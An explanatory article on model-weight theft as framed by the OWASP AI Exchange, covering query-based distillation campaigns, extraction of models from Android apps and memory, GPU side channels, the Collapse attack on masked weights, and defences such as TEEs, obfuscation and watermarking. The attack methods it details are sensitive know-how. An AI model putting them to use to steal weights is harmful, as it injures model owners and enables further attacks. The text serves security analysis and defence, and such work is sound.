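# Direct runtime model theft in the OWASP AI Exchange

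## What is direct runtime model theft, and how does it differ from copying a model through queries?

Direct runtime model theft is the theft of a machine-learning model's parameters from the system running it. The attacker breaks into that system, which may be a server, a phone or another machine, and copies the parameters. The term comes from the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security, which now calls the threat "direct runtime model leak".

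OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common flaws in web software. Rob van der Veer, who also works on international AI standards, founded its AI Exchange in 2022. According to the *AI Security Overview*, the Exchange has over 170 expert authors and over 300 pages, and anyone may reuse the text without permission or attribution. Contributors have supplied 70 pages to a draft European standard for the EU AI Act and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, so a definition in the Exchange may well appear in documents that companies have to follow. OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is a separate publication from a sister project. It covers only large language models and deliberately leaves things out because it is meant to raise awareness quickly. The Exchange is supposed to cover every kind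 of AI system, including rule-based ones.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections that uses them) can run the model on their own hardware indefinitely. Many models run only in the provider's data centre. Others run on edge devices, which are machines outside that data centre such as phones, cars and cameras, so the weights are on hardware that someone else owns. A common protection is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the rest of the machine, including the operating system, should be unable to read. Security researchers distinguish white-box access, where someone can see the weights and internals, from black-box access, where they see only inputs and outputs. Stealing the weights gives a black-box attacker white-box access,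 which leads to most of the damage.

### What the Exchange's entry covers

The OWASP AI Exchange sorts threats by how the attacker reaches the system: during development, through ordinary use of the model, or by attacking the running system in some other way. Direct runtime model theft belongs to the last group, which is covered in the chapter *Runtime conventional security threats*. An AI system is an IT system, so any ordinary attack can hit it, but other manuals already explain those attacks. The chapter therefore covers only attacks whose consequences are specific to AI. The entry on model theft is short for the same reason: it describes what is stolen and what follows from the loss, but not how an intruder gets in. The most similar threat in the chapter is runtime model poisoning, where the intruder gets into the same live system and changes the parameters instead of copying them.

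The Exchange defines direct runtime model theft as stealing model parameters by breaking into a live system, whether through executables, memory, or any other storage or transfer of parameter data in the production environment. Developers sometimes compile the weights into the program file and sometimes ship them as a separate file on disk. Operators also transfer weights whenever they send a new version to their servers or devices. The machine has to load the weights into memory to run the model, so a model encrypted on disk is usually readable in memory unless special hardware prevents it.

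The Exchange also counts leaks through side channels as direct runtime model theft. A side channel is a physical or timing trace of a computation that reveals something about it. The Exchange's examples are response times, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions during inference (running a trained model on an input). An attacker may infer the model's structure, the type of data it processes or particular parameter values from these traces, and may then use them in a later attack or to build a replica. Side channels fit the definition a little awkwardly, because someone who holds an antenna near a chip has not broken into anything in the usual sense and may obtain far less than a model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead treats side channels as one family of "model extraction", alongside copying through queries. A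 paper on "extraction" may therefore describe what the Exchange counts as direct runtime model theft.

Direct runtime model theft causes two harms. The first is loss of intellectual property, for instance to a competitor. The second is that a stolen copy helps the attacker carry out other attacks. Many attacks on AI systems work by trial and error on the input. In evasion, the attacker alters an input until the model misjudges it. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. A provider can slow or detect this experimenting when it happens on the provider's own system, but an attacker with a stolen copy can experiment in private and send only the finished input to the real target. Attacks that extract data from a model can be carried out entirely on the copy. These include model inversion (reconstructing part of the training set) and membership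 inference (finding out whether a given person or record was in it), which the OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* chapter describes as much more efficient with full access to the model. Stealing the weights therefore also exposes whatever the model memorised.

According to the OWASP AI Exchange, direct runtime model theft is a threat if the model is a trade secret or if any attack through its input is a risk, unless the model is already public and so doesn't need to be stolen. This exception is sound, but a private model fine-tuned from a public one only partly fits it. The company has a secret to lose, but attackers can already practise on the public original, and the Exchange's overview warns that a similar model is enough to prepare attacks unnoticed. The Exchange's risk-analysis questions are also narrower than this test, because they raise model theft only for organisations that train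 or fine-tune the model themselves. A firm that installs a supplier's secret model on its own machines could answer every question without learning that the threat applies to it.

An earlier PDF edition of the OWASP AI Exchange, from March 2025 or later, still has the title "direct runtime model theft" and gives no criterion for when the threat applies. Otherwise the description has hardly changed. The Exchange uses "leak" elsewhere for accidental exposure as well as attacks, but the current text still describes an attacker who steals parameters, so "theft" remains the more accurate label. The older edition's testing chapter also extended the threat to "critical components like the system prompt", the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model. The current edition has a separate entry for leaks of that material.

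### Copying a model through its answers

In query-based extraction, the attacker collects inputs and the model's outputs, then trains a new model to give the same outputs, without accessing the original model's weights. The attacker usually gets these input-output pairs by sending the model many queries, but the OWASP AI Exchange also includes pairs taken from logs or intercepted traffic.

For very simple models this can recover the weights exactly. Take logistic regression, which returns a probability y = σ(θᵀx), where x is the input, θ holds the weights and σ is the logistic function. An attacker who sees y can undo σ:

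log(y / (1 − y)) = θᵀx

That is a linear equation in the unknown weights. Each well-chosen query supplies another, so an attacker can recover a model with d weights and an intercept in d + 1 queries, provided the service returns precise probabilities and not just a label. Zhao and colleagues report that linear models usually take one to four queries per parameter. Exact recovery is also possible for some neural networks, those built from piecewise-linear units, where the attacker works out the geometry layer by layer. But the work required grows quickly with network size, and the survey concludes that the method is impractical for large networks.

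So against a large model, the attacker settles for a surrogate model, which performs about as well without being an exact copy. They choose the most informative queries their budget allows, record the answers and train the surrogate on them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, a practice called distillation. Zhao and colleagues cite an early result against a commercial language model, in which the surrogate performed similarly to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, with minimal resources.

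The scale is now much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, and using so many accounts was presumably meant to avoid per-user limits. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued in September by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, described the same tactic. It named six companies and said they deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms so that no single one would see the whole. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gave a headline figure of 151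 million training queries for Alibaba alone.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from the end of September 2026, states that the operators extracted the model's hidden reasoning by manipulating their conversations with it, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Under the Exchange's classification, the campaign falls entirely under input threats.

The Exchange currently uses "model exfiltration" to mean copying a model through queries, whereas most writing from frontier laboratories uses "exfiltration" to mean taking the weights themselves. A claim that a control "prevents exfiltration" is therefore unclear unless the reader knows which meaning the writer intended.

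### Three thefts compared

The Exchange describes a third way to copy a model, which it now calls a direct development-time model leak. The attacker takes the weights from the systems where engineers build the model, before deployment. The *Development-time threats* chapter mentions insiders, compromised repositories, weak storage controls and the supply chain.

| | Direct runtime model theft | Query-based extraction | Development-time model leak |
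|---|---|---|---|
| Current name in the Exchange | Direct runtime model leak | Model exfiltration | Direct development-time model leak |
| What the attacker touches | Program files, memory, storage or transfers in the live system; physical traces of its computation | The ordinary interface, or logs and traffic that hold inputs and outputs | Repositories, storage and insider access in the engineering environment; suppliers |
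| What the attacker obtains | The exact weights, or partial details from a side channel | A surrogate model; exact weights only for simple models | The exact weights, and possibly the architecture |
| Defences placed to notice | Security monitoring of the machines that run the model | Query monitoring, rate limits, checks for unusual inputs | Access control and logging where engineers work |

The last row matters most in practice, because it is easy to overlook that defences against one kind of copying do not help against another. Rate limits are an example. The OWASP AI Exchange describes an attack that needs 10,000 interactions with a model. A limit of one per minute stretches the attack to about 167 hours, or a week, which gives the operator a chance to detect it. An attacker who has the weights and a machine that answers ten queries a second can make the same 10,000 attempts in under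 17 minutes, with no account for the operator to suspend and no log to read. The attacker probably needs far fewer attempts, because white-box access lets them calculate how each small change to the input changes the output, while a black-box attacker has to guess. Query monitoring cannot detect the theft itself either, because copying a file generates no queries.

The AI Exchange recommends limits, monitoring and similar controls against input attacks "unless the attacker can use a similar or same model". It also lists protection against model theft as a separate control against input attacks. This seems right, because limits on the live interface help only while it is the only way to reach the model.

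The harms also differ. A surrogate built through queries mainly helps with evasion, because most other input attacks need a much closer copy than queries can usually provide. Stolen weights help with all of these attacks. Citing Anthropic, the OWASP AI Exchange adds that a competitor's copy may lack the original's protections against producing harmful content, but it lists this harm only under query copying. That looks like an omission, because someone with the stolen weights can retrain the full model, rather than an imitation, to remove those protections.

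The entry is also limited as guidance because it does not grade attackers. It covers a curious customer, a rival firm and an intelligence service in the same few sentences. Readers have to turn to the Exchange's general advice on risk analysis, which covers an attacker's capabilities, budget and motive. RAND, a US research institute, grades attackers explicitly and uses a wider definition of weight theft.

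The entry also never mentions edge devices. The closest the OWASP AI Exchange comes is a remark about edge device security under federated learning, a method of training one model across many separate machines. "Breaking into" a live system is different on a phone than on a guarded server, because the phone's owner can install any software, copy any accessible file, and take months over it without the company that made the model noticing. Researchers have measured model theft on such devices.

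## How are weights taken from phones and other edge devices?

Encryption alone cannot keep a model secret from the phone's owner, because the key and the decrypted weights must both be on the phone for the app to run the model. Developers accept this exposure because a model on the phone works without a connection and keeps the user's data off the company's servers. The weights pass through the app package, the phone's storage, its memory and often a graphics chip (GPU) or other accelerator, and an attacker can try to take them at each stage.

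### The app package and storage

Anyone can download an Android app and unpack it. If the developer has not encrypted the model, they can then copy the weights from a file inside the app. *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined 16,500 popular apps from 2018 and found 211 that used deep learning. Developers had encrypted only 19.2% of the models.

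To study model theft, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the device. An encrypted file looks like random data, so they measured how random each model file was and counted it as protected only if its randomness was close to the maximum. By that test, 602 of the 1,468 apps (41%) left their models unprotected. On Google Play, 26% of apps with on-device models protected them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 were unprotected, which is 65%, although the paper prints 77%.

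Some of these models were valuable. According to Sun and colleagues, 872 of the apps used liveness detection, which checks that a real person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. Banking and loan apps rely on such checks. One supplier, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year to license its software for offline use.

Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), ran the same kind of test on about 210,000 Android packages dating from 2020 onwards. They found some 16,500 model files, of which only about 3,000 were distinct, because many apps ship the same model. They could read 48.81% of all the files and 33.83% of the distinct ones straight from the package. These are shares of model files, so they should be compared with the older study's 65%, not its 41%, which is a share of apps. The lower figures don't necessarily show an improvement, because the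 two teams drew on different collections of apps, and Nayan and colleagues found the readable share rising between 2020 and 2023. Their totals also imply that readable models were more widely copied, with each appearing in about eight files on average, compared with about four for each protected model.

Some developers leave the model out of the package and have the app download it later. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model. Downloading the model later stops attackers who only unpack apps in bulk, but the file is still stored on a phone that an attacker may control. Encrypting the stored file helps only if the key is kept somewhere safer, and Nayan and colleagues cite cases where developers shipped the key in the same package as the model.

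### Memory

Once an app decrypts the weights, they sit in ordinary memory, where someone who controls the phone can look for them. Sun and colleagues tried this on 82 apps that appeared to encrypt their models. They triggered the machine-learning feature in 29 and recovered models from 18 of those. The paper reports this as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%, and 18 of all 82 is only 22%. The 62% figure is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because many of the failures came from apps that required a local bank account or phone number. It doesn't estimate the rate for protected apps in general, because the team chose most of the sample for the popularity of the models. Other apps used the same models, so the leak affected 347 apps in total, about two in five of those with protected models.

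The developer of one loan app encrypted each model, packed the encrypted files together and encrypted the pack, but the weights were still readable in memory once the app had decrypted them. Of the 15 recovered models that the paper describes, 12 were still intact when the app had finished using them and was freeing the memory.

Nayan and colleagues tried the same software on ten encrypted models from newer apps, picked at random from the 27 in formats it could handle, and recovered nothing complete and useful. Some apps again required local registration, others resisted the monitoring software, and it was often hard to tell where in memory a model began and ended. These obstacles mean that each theft takes manual work, though they don't protect the weights in memory. Someone can collect thousands of unprotected models from app packages with a script, whereas memory theft suits an attacker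 who wants one particular model.

### From a stolen file to a usable model

An attacker who has the file still needs to know what input the model takes and what its outputs mean. Sun and colleagues judged that more than 81% of the apps in their study contained models an attacker could use directly. For the others, the app can supply what is missing, because its code already prepares the input, decrypts the model and interprets the output. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a systematic review from May 2026 by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, describes DeMistify, a tool that isolates this part of an app and runs it on demand, so encryption is little obstacle. The tool worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (82.73%).

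Compilation is a harder obstacle because it turns a model's layers into machine code, which may leave no recognisable model file to open. The weights are still in the program as data, but the attacker has to work out which piece of code performs which operation before they can retrain the model or calculate attacks on it. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) describes a way to do this for the type of processor used in most PCs, using a classifier that labels each function in the program with one or more standard operations. Every label was correct for programs compiled with Glow. The mistakes in programs from another compiler, TVM, occurred mostly where it had merged several operations into one function, and a few consistency rules corrected all the mistakes.

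Tsiatsikas and colleagues report two later methods. The first rebuilt 18 common models from TVM's output with 99% accuracy. The second works on TensorFlow Lite, Google's format for phones, which keeps the weights but removes what is needed to calculate how a small change to the input affects the output. It converted 92.6% of 244 real-world models into a form that allows this calculation. Attacks that used the calculation then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for black-box attacks. The second result is stronger evidence about phones, because the 18 models in the first were well-known designs.

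### What the accelerator reveals

More than half of the machine-learning apps in the 2020 study used the GPU to speed up their models, which requires moving the weights between memory and the GPU. Nayan and colleagues describe an attack called Hermes that copies an entire model, including its weights, from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the link between a computer's main processor and its graphics card. Driver-assistance computers often have this layout, while phones usually combine the processor and GPU on one chip.

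Encrypting memory traffic hides the data but not the pattern of reads and writes. Hu, Liang and colleagues tested how much an attacker can learn from that pattern in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019). They published the method as *DeepSniffer* (2020), the only side-channel attack named in the OWASP AI Exchange entry. The attacker monitors which memory addresses the GPU uses and when, but not the data itself.

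A GPU performs each layer as a series of small programs called kernels, and a typical network needs between 65 and 1,500 of them. Hu and colleagues recorded how long each kernel ran and how much data it read and wrote. Using only these measurements, they misidentified about 30% of kernels. But layers follow one another in fairly predictable orders, as words do in a sentence, so the team used a speech-recognition technique that corrects each guess based on the surrounding sequence. This reduced errors to between 1.7% and 13.2% of the layer sequence, depending on the network's complexity. They found the connections between layers by looking for memory addresses that one layer wrote and a later layer read, and inferred each layer's size from the volume of data it read and wrote.

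This recovers the architecture but none of the weights. The attacker still has to train a surrogate on the victim model's answers, but can now give it the right structure. In the team's tests, altered images prepared on such surrogates fooled the victim model 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% when the attacker had to guess the architecture. The team used Nvidia's profiling software to produce the measurements that a probe on the wires would have collected. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results but could not get the method to work on models from real apps, because the log files were incompatible. This software limitation does not show that those models were safe.

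Profiling software can also leak a model's architecture. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that reads a log of how long each operation takes on an Arm Mali G52, a GPU for phones. With the compiler's optimisation level fixed, the attack identified the architecture every time. Hiding the names of the operations reduced accuracy only to 97.2%, since the timings remained. *InferNet* (2023) uses even less detail, comparing summary statistics from a GPU with those of known architectures. Using only the three most informative kernel features, it was nearly always right across 90 architectures, including large language models. Accuracy fell to 75% across different GPUs.

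The OWASP AI Exchange groups a model's structure with its parameter values when it describes side channels, but the evidence that attackers can recover the structure is much stronger. Nayan and colleagues list 14 attacks that use hardware traffic or physical traces. Eight of them target weights or the whole model, and none of those eight had public code that the team could find. They could reproduce only two of the 14, the attack by Hu and colleagues and one that deduces some of the weights by disturbing neighbouring memory cells. The second would not run on models from real apps. Recovering an architecture through a side channel is therefore well demonstrated, but outsiders have had little chance to check the results for recovering a full set of weights. The difference matters commercially because many apps use a published architecture and keep only the weights secret.

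### How the studies compare

Tsiatsikas and colleagues call physical attacks the most potent and reliable kind, with success rates of 97.2% to 100%, against 33.83% to 99% for attacks on intellectual property, but these percentages measure different things. The 100% is how often an attacker identified an architecture on one GPU. The 33.83% is the share of distinct model files that developers had left readable, and anyone who opens one of those files has the weights. Their review also describes all 16,500 models in the 2024 study as extracted, although that study's team could read only about half.

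The review covers 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences. About two thirds of the defence papers concern intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. The reviewers conclude that research is unbalanced, but the imbalance may partly reflect how they searched. Their 17 attack papers include neither the 2020 app study nor the work by Hu and colleagues, and only two cover physical attacks. Nayan and colleagues, whose list is longer, found more side-channel attacks than defences against them.

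None of the 17 attack papers lists a language model on a phone as its target, although five defence papers from 2024 and 2025 cover protecting language models. The large app counts all come from Android, and the yearly figures in the newest one end in 2023, so they don't show how well developers protect language models on newer phones or models in cars and cameras.

### One exposed device, many targets

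An app store sends the same model to every phone, so an attacker who opens one copy can prepare attacks on all the others. Different apps often share models too. Sun and colleagues found one liveness-detection model in 81 apps. Even a distinct model may closely resemble others. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, found that many app models were fine-tuned versions of public ones. They matched the models in ten real apps to similar public models, used those to prepare altered inputs, and successfully attacked all ten apps.

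*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) measures what happens if each device gets a slightly different version of the model. Its system, VeilNN, creates these versions by adding units whose effects cancel out, making small changes to the weights, and splitting or merging layers. The paper then tests whether altered images prepared on one version fool the others. An attacker with the original model fooled the modified versions 80.03% of the time, while an attacker with only one modified version fooled the others 45.51% of the time. Giving each device its own version therefore removes a good part of the danger, but only as long as the original stays secret.

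All but one of the other defences Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse than VeilNN. Adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, stopped none of the attacks between devices. A network with randomised layers stopped at most 5.19%, and only 0.78% when the attacker could try ten times. Retraining a separate model for each device stopped between 29.83% and 44.29%, depending on the strength of the attack, but it is expensive. VeilNN stopped an average of 49.19% across five types of attack and changed the models' performance on their original task by an average of 3.29%. The tests used standard image benchmarks, not apps from a store.

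## How well do the recommended controls protect a model on a device?

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends the same controls against direct runtime model theft whether the model runs in a guarded data centre or on a customer's phone. On a phone, the controls have to work against the phone's owner. Most of the controls are meant to keep the weights secret, but watermarking and limiting sensitive data mainly help after someone has stolen the weights.

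### Access control and encryption

The Exchange starts with ordinary security for stored parameters, such as access control and encryption. Access control stops one app from reading another app's model, but the phone's owner can get around it by jailbreaking the phone. Encryption protects the model file in storage and in transit, and it defeats scripts that collect readable models from app packages. It does not protect the decrypted copy the app needs while it runs.

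Getting that copy out of memory may be easier than older tests suggested. For *THEMIS*, a 2025 study of watermarking, Huang, Zhang and colleagues first had to extract the models they wanted to mark. The method from the 2020 app study recovered a third of their 21 encrypted models. They then traced the calls each app made while running its model and used the captured data to fill in what was missing, which raised the total to 19. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of the earlier failures were due to the tools, not the encryption.

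### Trusted execution environments on phones

A TEE can fill this gap, because the phone decrypts the model only in memory that its operating system cannot read. Many phones have a TEE called Arm TrustZone. It divides the hardware into a normal side that runs the operating system and apps, and a secure side that runs small trusted programs.

A language model is much larger than the programs the secure side usually runs. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026; first described in November 2025) measured the problem on a development board with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The model needs about 8 GB of memory, and phones have at most 24 GB, so reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps. Borrowing it for each request is slow. TrustZone can protect only a few unbroken stretches of memory, so the system first has to move other programs' data out of the way.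 Moving that data, setting up, and reading and decrypting the model file added 11.6 seconds before the first word of the answer.

The secure side also usually has no access to the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up AI calculations. Without it, processing a prompt of 512 tokens (word fragments) took 164 seconds. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) found a similar problem on a desktop computer with a small, four-layer version of LLaMA-2. The model generated 17.40 tokens a second on the GPU, 2.23 on the main processor and 1.81 inside a TEE. Losing the GPU therefore caused most of the slowdown, and the TEE itself added fairly little.

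TZ-LLM addresses both problems. A model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the system loads and decrypts later layers while earlier ones are running. Afterwards it releases the memory in reverse order, which keeps the protected memory contiguous. The full NPU driver stays on the normal side and schedules access to the chip. A driver of about 1,000 lines on the secure side takes control of the chip whenever the protected model needs it.

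How much TZ-LLM costs depends on the comparison. Across four models and three benchmarks:

- It produced the first word 76.1% to 90.9% sooner than a simple TEE version without these improvements.
- It took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first word than an unprotected model that also loads from storage for each request. It generated the following words 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.
- Against an unprotected model already in memory, the overhead before the first word was 2.5 to 3.7 times on short chat prompts, but only 8.1% to 21.2% on the two benchmarks with longer prompts.

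Many users would probably accept these delays. But app developers can't add TZ-LLM on their own, because it requires changes to the phone's operating system and to the software on its secure side. Huang and colleagues also say that the difficulty of supporting third-party models is an obstacle to using TEEs widely on phones.

The OWASP AI Exchange says a TEE can be "highly effective", including against side-channel attacks such as DeepSniffer, which recovers a model's architecture from memory traffic and timings. This is a fair description for software attacks. Wang and colleagues explain how their design resists a compromised operating system, malicious apps and other chips that try to read protected memory, although this is an analysis, not a test by outside attackers.

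The claim about side channels is much weaker. Wang and colleagues exclude side-channel and physical attacks from the threats they defend against. TrustZone does not require the phone to encrypt its memory, so someone who can read the memory chips directly may get the weights. TZ-LLM also reveals to the normal side how large each block of weights is and how long each NPU job takes, similar to the information DeepSniffer uses. Wang and colleagues expect this to expose the model's structure at most, and suggest dummy loading and dummy computation as remedies.

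No published side-channel attack appears to have stolen a language model's weights from a device, but researchers have taken weights from other neural networks inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). HyperTheft (2024), for example, does this by exploiting patterns in the encrypted data. A TEE's isolation therefore doesn't guarantee protection against side channels, and the Exchange should treat isolation and side-channel protection separately.

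### Noise and shielding

The Exchange also recommends "masking", by which it means adding random delays or noise during inference so that response times reveal less. In cryptography, masking usually means splitting each secret value into random shares so that no single measurement reveals it. The formal proof the Exchange cites is about splitting secrets, so it does not show that random delays work.

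Random noise is weak protection against someone who can repeat the measurement. If the noise is independent each time, averaging n measurements reduces it by a factor of √n. For example, if the noise is ten times as large as the timing difference the attacker wants to see, averaging 10,000 runs reduces it to a tenth of that difference. At one run a second this takes less than three hours, and nobody limits how often a phone's owner runs the model. Delays also don't hide which memory addresses a chip reads or how much data it moves.

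Physical shielding weakens the electromagnetic or acoustic signals that reach a nearby sensor. However, a phone's owner can open the case and remove the shielding, and shielding does not affect measurements made by software. It makes more sense for a device that strangers can approach but not open, such as a camera on a wall.

### Hiding the model in its file

The Exchange defines model obfuscation as storing the model in a confusing way, so that an attacker who reaches the storage has difficulty extracting and understanding the model. Its example is from *ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for TensorFlow Lite models. The tool replaces the layers' names with random strings, moves the weights out of the model file into the compiled code that runs it, and gives false sizes for the layers' outputs. It then adds fake connections and layers. A modified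 version of TensorFlow Lite ignores the fakes and computes the correct answer.

In tests on ten models, the predictions did not change. Running time rose by about 1% and memory use by about 20%, and the combined size of the model and its software grew by 3 to 60 MB. A standard tool for reading these model files could no longer find the weights or the real layer types.

The weights are still on the phone, however, and the software has to use their correct values. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that exploits this by watching the app while it runs and extracting the weights and the connections between layers. This sort of obfuscation is useful against bulk copying from app packages, but much less useful against someone willing to run the app and observe it.

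### Masking weights for an untrusted GPU

Researchers also use "obfuscation" for a method meant to protect the weights while the model runs. The TEE gives the phone's GPU a disguised copy of the weights, the GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the TEE removes the effect of the disguise from the result. If attackers couldn't recover the original weights from the disguised copy, this would combine the GPU's speed with the TEE's secrecy.

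A different team, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, tested this in September 2026. Let X be the input to a layer and W its matrix of weights, so that the layer has to compute XW. They showed that the disguises in seven published schemes are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

Here W̃ is the matrix that the GPU sees, and the other symbols are:

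- S, a sparse matrix. Nearly all its entries are zero, so it changes only a few weights.
- L, a low-rank matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. It can change every weight, but only along a few directions.
- D, a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each column by its own number.
- Π, a permutation matrix, which shuffles the columns.

The TEE knows all four and recovers the true result from the GPU's answer:

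XW = XW̃Π⁻¹D⁻¹ − XS − XL

Every step takes little computation. For a layer with 768 columns and an L of rank 2, computing XL takes about 0.5% as many multiplications as computing XW. Adding a completely random matrix would hide W much better, but removing it afterwards would require as much computation from the TEE as doing the whole multiplication itself.

These operations take little compute, but they barely hide the direction of each column. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model, and one tiny layer ends up with the columns (3, 4) and (4, −2). The TEE doubles the first, halves the second and swaps them, so the GPU receives (2, −1) and (6, 8). But (6, 8) still points in the same direction as (3, 4).

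The attacker now downloads the public base model, where the same layer has the columns (3.1, 3.9) and (4, −2.2). The cosine between two columns is 1 when they point the same way. The cosine of (6, 8) with the first base column is 0.9996, and with the second it is 0.14, so the attacker knows that (6, 8) corresponds to the first. Shrinking (6, 8) to the length of that base column gives (2.99, 3.99), which is almost exactly the secret column.

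S hardly affects this, because changing a few entries in a long column barely changes its direction. L is harder to remove. Some schemes regularly replace L, D and Π to stop attackers from accumulating observations, but each replacement gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, and four versions are enough to work out L. The attack, called Collapse, then matches the columns to the base model, corrects their lengths and fine-tunes the result on data collected by querying the model, using no more than 1% as much data as the original training.

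Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse against five of the published schemes, with ten combinations of model and task. The surrogate models' average accuracy was between 90.3% and 90.6% for each scheme, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with full access to the weights and only 62.5% for one who ignored the masked weights and fine-tuned the public base on the same small dataset. Combining all four operations in one scheme lowered the surrogates' average only to 90.0%.

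The largest model in these tests had 1.5 billion parameters, and every task was classification, so the results are weaker evidence about larger models that write long answers. Each accuracy figure also comes from a single run. The attack depends on a known public base model, so the attacker would have nothing to match the columns against if a company had trained its model from scratch. This assumption often holds for phones, because many app models are fine-tuned versions of public ones.

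The team also proposes a repair that blends pairs of columns and pairs of rows, so that no exposed column is a copy of an original. Collapse averaged 62.2% against this repair, about the same as ignoring the masked weights. But the team did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and does not claim that the disguise is secure in general. The repair may still leak something, though, because on one sentiment task the surrogate of a half-billion-parameter model reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% without the masked weights.

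Speed is also a problem. In the team's prototype, one block of BERT, a small language model, took 903 milliseconds with the repair and about as long with an older scheme. The GPU was computing for less than 5 milliseconds of that time. The rest went to masking, unmasking and moving data. Better code would reduce this overhead, but TZ-LLM avoids it by letting the secure side use the accelerator directly.

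*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) removes the most informative low-rank part of the weights before the model is shipped. Authorised users restore it with an add-on and keys that a TEE is supposed to protect. This added less than 1% overhead at run time. Without the keys, an image generator's score for matching its prompts fell from 0.267 to 0.118, but fine-tuning on 100,000 samples raised it to 0.231, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The model needs the keys every time it runs, and the team did not consider an attacker who obtains them.

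### Watermarks and sensitive data

A watermark lets an owner show that a suspect model is a copy. In the usual method, the owner trains the model to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contains a secret pattern. The owner can then send such images to a suspect app and check its answers, without seeing the weights.

Many app developers don't know how to do this, so Huang and colleagues built THEMIS for app stores to use on submitted apps. It extracts the model, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new weights for one layer and repackages the app. It worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%). In most of the failures the team describes, THEMIS could not get past encryption or protection against repackaging.

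In separate tests on standard image models, the watermark reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point when the original training data was available. Without any of that data, it reduced accuracy by 3.5 to 12.8 points. An app store will usually be closer to the second case, because developers keep their training data private. A developer who adds the watermark during training avoids this problem.

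The mark survived three attacks that trained a new model on the watermarked model's answers. The team did not test whether fine-tuning or pruning (deleting less important weights) would remove it, because on-device formats don't support training. This reason is weak because other researchers have already converted most TensorFlow Lite models they tried into a form that supports the necessary calculations, and THEMIS also makes the models writable. The mark is also a deliberate backdoor, so anyone who learns the secret pattern can make a traffic-sign or skin-cancer app give the wrong answer.

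The team acknowledges that even a watermark nobody can remove does not prevent theft. It helps when a competitor releases the stolen model in a product that the owner can query, but not when a thief keeps the copy private and uses it to prepare attacks.

Limiting sensitive data means leaving out personal or confidential records that the model doesn't need. This reduces what a thief can extract from the weights, and it is the only control on the list that works equally well no matter how the thief got them. It doesn't protect the model's commercial value or the people who rely on its answers.

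### Which controls to combine

For a low-value model, such as a lightly fine-tuned public image classifier, it makes sense to encrypt the file, keep the key out of the app package and leave sensitive records out of the training data. File obfuscation is worth adding if the app can spare the memory. A TEE would be hard to justify, because a thief would gain little from stealing the model and can already practise attacks on the public original.

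A bank's face-verification model or a company's own language model needs more protection. The best-supported option is to run the whole model inside a TEE that can also use the phone's accelerator, and to encrypt the model file with a key that only the TEE can use. A watermark added during training gives the owner some evidence if a copy appears on the market, and leaving out sensitive data limits the damage to other people.

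Many phones can't yet run a third party's model this way. On those phones, weight masking may delay an attacker, but a developer should not rely on it for a model fine-tuned from a public base. If the weights are valuable enough that someone would open the phone and probe its memory, keeping them on a server is safer.

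## How much protection do frontier model weights need on servers?

A company that runs its model only on servers controls the hardware, the building and every connection out of it, unlike an app developer whose model runs on customers' phones. The company may also attract much stronger attackers. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and training one reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

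Those figures appear in *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), the best-known public attempt to specify how much protection such a model needs. Unlike the OWASP AI Exchange, RAND grades attackers by what they can do and lists the defences needed against each grade.

### How RAND grades attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Most have real precedents, and RAND included a few others because experts thought them likely or vouched for secret cases. The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method.

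Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) describes the attacker, and each security level (SL1 to SL5) should stop attackers at the matching OC level. Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

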